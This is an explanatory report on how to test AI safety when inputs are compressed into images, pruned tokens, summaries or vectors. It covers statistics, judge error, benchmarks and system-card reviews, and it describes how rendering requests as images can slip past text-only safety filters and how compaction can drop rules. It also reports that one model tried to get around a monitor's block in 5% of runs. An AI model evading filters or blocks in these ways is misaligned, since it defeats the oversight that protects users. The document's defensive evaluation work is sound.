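Evaluations should control for input length because a shorter input can itself make a model safer. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 20% of sessions with a full history of 100,000 tokens, 20% when a short summary replaces that history, and 5% with an uncompressed history as short as the summary. Shortening the history then lowers the violation rate by 15 percentage points, and compression raises it by the same amount. Comparing only the full history with the summary would miss both effects because they cancel out.

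For text rendered as an image, the tester can pad the typed version to the same number of tokens. Attaching a blank image to the typed version also helps, since an image alone can change how often a model refuses.

The most direct way to test whether compression caused a safety failure is to restore what it removed. If a summary dropped a rule, the tester puts the rule back into the same summary and reruns the agent, as in the controlled test of compaction. A separate run should add an irrelevant sentence of the same length at the same place, because new text near the end of the context might change behaviour whatever it contains. Learned vectors have no missing sentence to restore, so the tester can instead add the user's request as ordinary text and check whether the model refuses again.

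### Why one compression ratio isn't enough

Attack success can peak at intermediate settings, as Song and colleagues found with image resolution. Leaks of system prompts from a trimmed cache can also peak at intermediate settings, so a test needs to cover many settings.

Tests should range from no compression to the point where the model can no longer understand the input, with several settings in between. The setting to vary depends on the technique: the pixel density of a page, the share of vision tokens kept, the number of vectors, the bits per stored number, or the length of a summary and how many times the agent has compacted its history. At each setting, the tester should record how well the model understands the input as well as the unsafe rate. The tester should also calculate the compression ratio from the tokens the model actually processed, because a service may shrink a large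 image before the model receives it, and the ratio implied by the setting can then be wrong.

Testing more settings also raises the chance of a false alarm. If compression had no effect at any of nine settings, and each test had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. The tests use the same requests, so they aren't fully independent, but the problem remains. One solution is to use half of the requests to find the worst setting and the other half to measure its effect.

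How to summarize a sweep depends on who controls the setting. If a company fixes the resolution, the rate at that resolution matters most. If users can upload their own images, an attacker can try all nine resolutions and keep the one that works. The tester should then count a request as unsafe if any of the nine attempts succeeds, and compare the result with nine attempts at the typed version. Comparing nine image attempts with one typed attempt would make images look more dangerous even if the form of the input had no effect.

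### Counting the answers that changed

Suppose a tester runs 400 harmful requests with and without compression. With compression, 40 answers change from safe to unsafe and 10 change from unsafe to safe. The share of unsafe answers therefore rises by 30 out of 400, or 7.5 percentage points.

McNemar's test estimates whether chance could explain this. The 350 pairs that stayed the same don't show which way compression pushes the model, so the test uses only the 50 that changed. If compression had no effect, about half of those should have changed in each direction. With b answers that became unsafe and c that became safe, the statistic is

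χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 10)² / (40 + 10) = 18.

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 18 or more only about twice in 100,000 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the net change is roughly 4 to 11 points. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) applies the same test to 300 pairs of prompts that differ only in the victim's relationship to the person causing harm.

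The same net change can be much weaker evidence. If 165 answers had become unsafe and 135 had become safe, the difference would still be 30, but the statistic would be only 900/300 = 3. The model's decisions would have become unstable without clearly becoming less safe. A report should therefore give both counts, not just the net change.

The formula is unreliable when few answers change. If five answers become unsafe and none becomes safe, it gives a value of 5, which looks significant, but five coin tosses would all land on the same side 2 times in 32, or about 6% of the time. *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* (2026) uses the exact version of the test, which calculates this probability directly.

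All of this assumes that the pairs are independent. If a tester generates five continuations from each of 20 summaries, the analysis should treat the 100 results as 20 groups. Similarly, if hundreds of harmful requests are built from a handful of jailbreak templates, the analysis should group the results by template.

A paired test of one model also can't show which of two models is safer with compressed input. *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* compares pairs of models that answer questions from retrieved documents, where one model was clearly more accurate with the original text. Their ranking reversed more often when the documents were compressed than when the test was repeated with the original text. The difference was about 15 percentage points on one set of questions and 33 on another. These results are about accuracy, but safety rankings could change in the same way, so a company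 choosing between models should test both with the compression it plans to use.

### What to score, and how judges err

Safety evaluations need to score at least five outcomes separately, because a gain on one can cancel out a loss on another in a single score. For example, rendering text as images can make a model less likely to refuse a harmful request but also less likely to obey a planted instruction.

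| Outcome | What to count | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Requests the model declines | An irrelevant answer to a misread request counts as a failure to refuse |
| Harmfulness | Answers that would really help someone cause harm | Judges disagree about vague or partial answers |
| Planted instructions followed | Cases where the model does what the attacker wanted | An attack may fail because the model misread an account number |
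| Rules retained | Rules still present after compression | A judge may accept a paraphrase that has lost an exception |
| Rules violated | Actions that break a rule | The rate depends on how often a request tempts the model to break it |

The rules that a summary keeps may differ from the rules that the model follows. A model may follow a rule that its summary omitted, by luck or general good sense, or break one that the summary kept. When the context is compressed into learned vectors or an encrypted summary, testers can't read it to check which rules survived, so they can measure only violations.

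Language models grade the answers in most of these tests, and they identify refusals much more reliably than harm. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a study of safety across languages, measured agreement between two judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For refusal, kappa was about 0.95 on answers from both Gemini and DeepSeek models. For unsafe compliance, it was 0.47 on Gemini answers and 0.21 on DeepSeek answers.

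Switching from one judge to the other raised Gemini's measured rate of unsafe compliance from 6.4% to 17.4%. However, one of the differences between conditions that the study was designed to measure fell only from 11.5 to 9.9 percentage points. This supports using paired tests, because a judge that is too strict or too lenient with everything distorts the rates in both conditions but has less effect on the difference between them.

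The judge's errors cancel only if it errs in the same way on answers from both conditions. Compression might make answers shorter, vaguer or more likely to begin with a transcription, and those features, rather than the harm, could affect the judge's verdict. People should therefore check a sample of answers from both conditions, especially pairs where the verdict changed. Nguyen and Lin used a judge whose weights anyone can download, because a commercial judge may change or disappear before other researchers can repeat the test.

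Safety tests should include open-ended requests as well as multiple-choice questions. Some tests use multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects because they are easy to score. However, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that this format suppresses refusal in two open models, apparently because they commit to an answer letter in their middle layers before refusal can develop. If a tester compressed such questions and saw no drop in refusal, it might be because the models hardly refused the uncompressed versions.

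### What current benchmarks measure

*Fico* (Tu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the most relevant benchmarks for text rendered as images. It uses seven versions of documents that run from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, varying how sharp and dense the pages are. The paper tests 13 general vision-language models and three specialised text-reading models on transcribing the page, finding a hidden fact and answering questions about the document.

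Performance fell steeply when the pages became denser or less sharp. It fell less on question answering than on the other tasks, because low-level detail disappeared before the overall meaning did. Doing well on one task was also a poor predictor of doing well on the others. So in a safety test, a model's ability to answer questions about a page isn't enough to show that it can read the rules on it.

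Fico's controlled versions are a good basis for a sweep, but none of its three tasks measures refusal, obedience to planted instructions or compliance with a developer's rules. Researchers could add those tests with few changes to the pages by putting a rule or a planted command in each version of a document, then comparing the model's behaviour with its accuracy on the same page.

For pruning, Li and colleagues propose a measure in *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* that keeps newly correct answers from masking lost ones. It is the share of originally correct answers that survive:

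preservation = (answers correct both before and after pruning) / (answers correct before pruning).

Methods can rank differently on preservation than on the usual average score. With 64 vision tokens left in LLaVA-1.5, CDPruner kept 96.9% of the original average score and SparseVLM kept 88.1%, but SparseVLM had higher preservation, at 93.3% to CDPruner's 89.3%.

This reversal is weaker evidence of hidden losses than it looks, because some of it may come from a change in scoring. The relative scores use each benchmark's own scoring rules. If both measures counted the same answers as correct, a method's relative score could never be lower than its preservation, because the relative score also includes wrong answers that became right. SparseVLM's relative score is about five points lower than its preservation.

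The idea still works well for safety. A tester can take the harmful requests that a model refused without compression and report how many it still refuses with compression. But this measure counts only lost refusals, and a model whose answers vary between runs will lose some even when the input stays the same. Repeating the uncompressed run shows how many losses to expect from this variation, and counting newly refused requests shows whether gains offset the losses.

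Li and colleagues also group questions by how many of ten random prunings still let the model answer correctly. The gap between the best and worst pruning methods was 6.9 points on questions answered correctly after at least eight prunings, and 27.6 points on those answered correctly after three or fewer. Safety researchers could group harmful requests the same way and concentrate on those where refusal depends on which tokens remain. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Using the Right Benchmark*, filter out uninformative questions by using a shrunken image as the comparison.

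Token counts are also a poor measure of how much compression speeds up a model. On one benchmark, SparseVLM kept 4 vision tokens and made the model 1.83 times as fast, while DivPrune kept 49 and made it 1.95 times as fast. Li and colleagues therefore compare methods at their fastest settings that preserve a required share of correct answers. A developer could apply the same approach to safety, for example by choosing the fastest setting that preserves at least 99% of the model's refusals of harmful requests without making it refuse more harmless ones.

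The nine benchmarks cover everyday photographs, text in images, science questions and objects that models wrongly claim to see, but none tests how models respond to harmful requests.

### Who should run the tests?

Developers can't test a model before release on every form of input that other companies' software will produce. A tool like pxpipe may render the text as images, or an agent's harness may summarize it with a prompt the developer has never tried. Nguyen and Lin consider systems in which one program passes only vectors to the model, so whoever runs the model has no original text to compare them with.

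It is most practical for whoever changes the form of the input to test the change, since they have both versions. Model developers would test the compaction and image resizing they provide, and publish refusal rates for text rendered as images at several densities. The maker of a rendering tool would test its default settings on each model the tool supports. Companies that run models would test cache trimming and lower precision, which their customers can't observe.

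Customers still need to test the whole system, because only they know their rules. They can do this without a collection of dangerous requests. A shop could connect its assistant to a fake payment tool, tell the assistant never to issue a refund above $500, run a long conversation until the harness compacts it, and then ask for an $800 refund. It could then repeat the test without compaction and compare the results.

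But customers can make that comparison only if they can turn compression off. A company that trims every customer's cache could let them turn trimming off for testing, which might be more useful than a general assurance that trimming is safe.

Evaluation results also go out of date when the model changes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in vision, among other areas, and better vision could change which resolution is most dangerous. Updates to the harness, the summary prompt or the font can also make earlier results outdated.

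### Can the safety filter read the compressed input?

Many AI products use a separate filter to screen requests before the main model answers them. If that filter reads only text and runs after the product converts the text to an image, it may have nothing to check unless something transcribes the image first. Running the filter before the conversion lets it read every word.

Testing the model alone can miss an increase in harmful answers caused by compression. Suppose a text filter blocks 90 of 100 typed harmful requests and the model refuses 80% of the rest, so two succeed. If software turns the requests into images before they reach the filter, and the filter blocks none of them, a model that still refuses 80% will answer 20. Harmful answers have increased tenfold even though the model's refusal rate hasn't changed.

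A text-only filter on the provider's side would run after pxpipe has converted parts of the input, so it could still read the latest request but might miss harmful material in older turns.

Some filters examine images. OpenAI's safety documentation for its image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.5, describes a monitor that checks all text and image input and can block either. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* describes ShieldGemma 2, a model that classifies images by safety category, and recommends it as an input filter for vision-language models. But a filter built to recognize violent pictures may not detect a violent request in small print, and one that does read text may fail at the same resolutions as the model it protects.

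Text that will be compressed into learned vectors needs screening before it is encoded, because ordinary filters can't process the vectors. Summaries are easier to screen, but a filter that looks for harmful content won't detect that a summary has left out a rule. A tester should record separately whether the filter flagged an input and whether the model refused it, then repeat the test with the filter off.

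### What the system cards report

AI companies describe the safety tests of a new model in a document called a system card or model card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of prohibited requests that combine text and images. Astra generally gave safe responses more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hateful content, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The card doesn't include results for the same requests written as plain text, so it can't show how much the images affected safety.

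Astra also resisted 99.79% of planted instructions in OpenAI's own automated test, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, used 1,810 attacks against agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the attacks on computer-using agents may have arrived in screenshots, but these overall figures don't separate attacks in text from attacks in images.

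OpenAI also tests whether Astra respects restrictions, which is closer to the problem of rules lost in compaction. In one test, each run begins just after a second model has blocked an agent's action and told it not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. But the warning is still recent in the context, so the test doesn't show whether Astra would respect it several hours and several summaries later.

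The card's sections on images, jailbreaks and planted instructions don't describe any test that compares a typed request with the same request rendered as an image, or that compares how well the model follows rules before and after compaction. OpenAI ran its main safety tests on the model without the product's other safeguards, so the results also don't show whether the product's filters can read text in images.

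*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for Anthropic's latest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which were released in November 2026. The review goes section by section, including one on prompt injection in agents. That topic could cover instructions in screenshots or in a compacted history, but the heading doesn't show whether Anthropic tested either.

Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports separate safety scores for text and image inputs. Compared with Gemini 3.0 Pro, the score changed by 0.10 percentage points for text and by 0.33 points in the opposite direction for images. These figures compare one model with its predecessor, so they can't show whether either model is less safe when it receives the same words as an image rather than as text.
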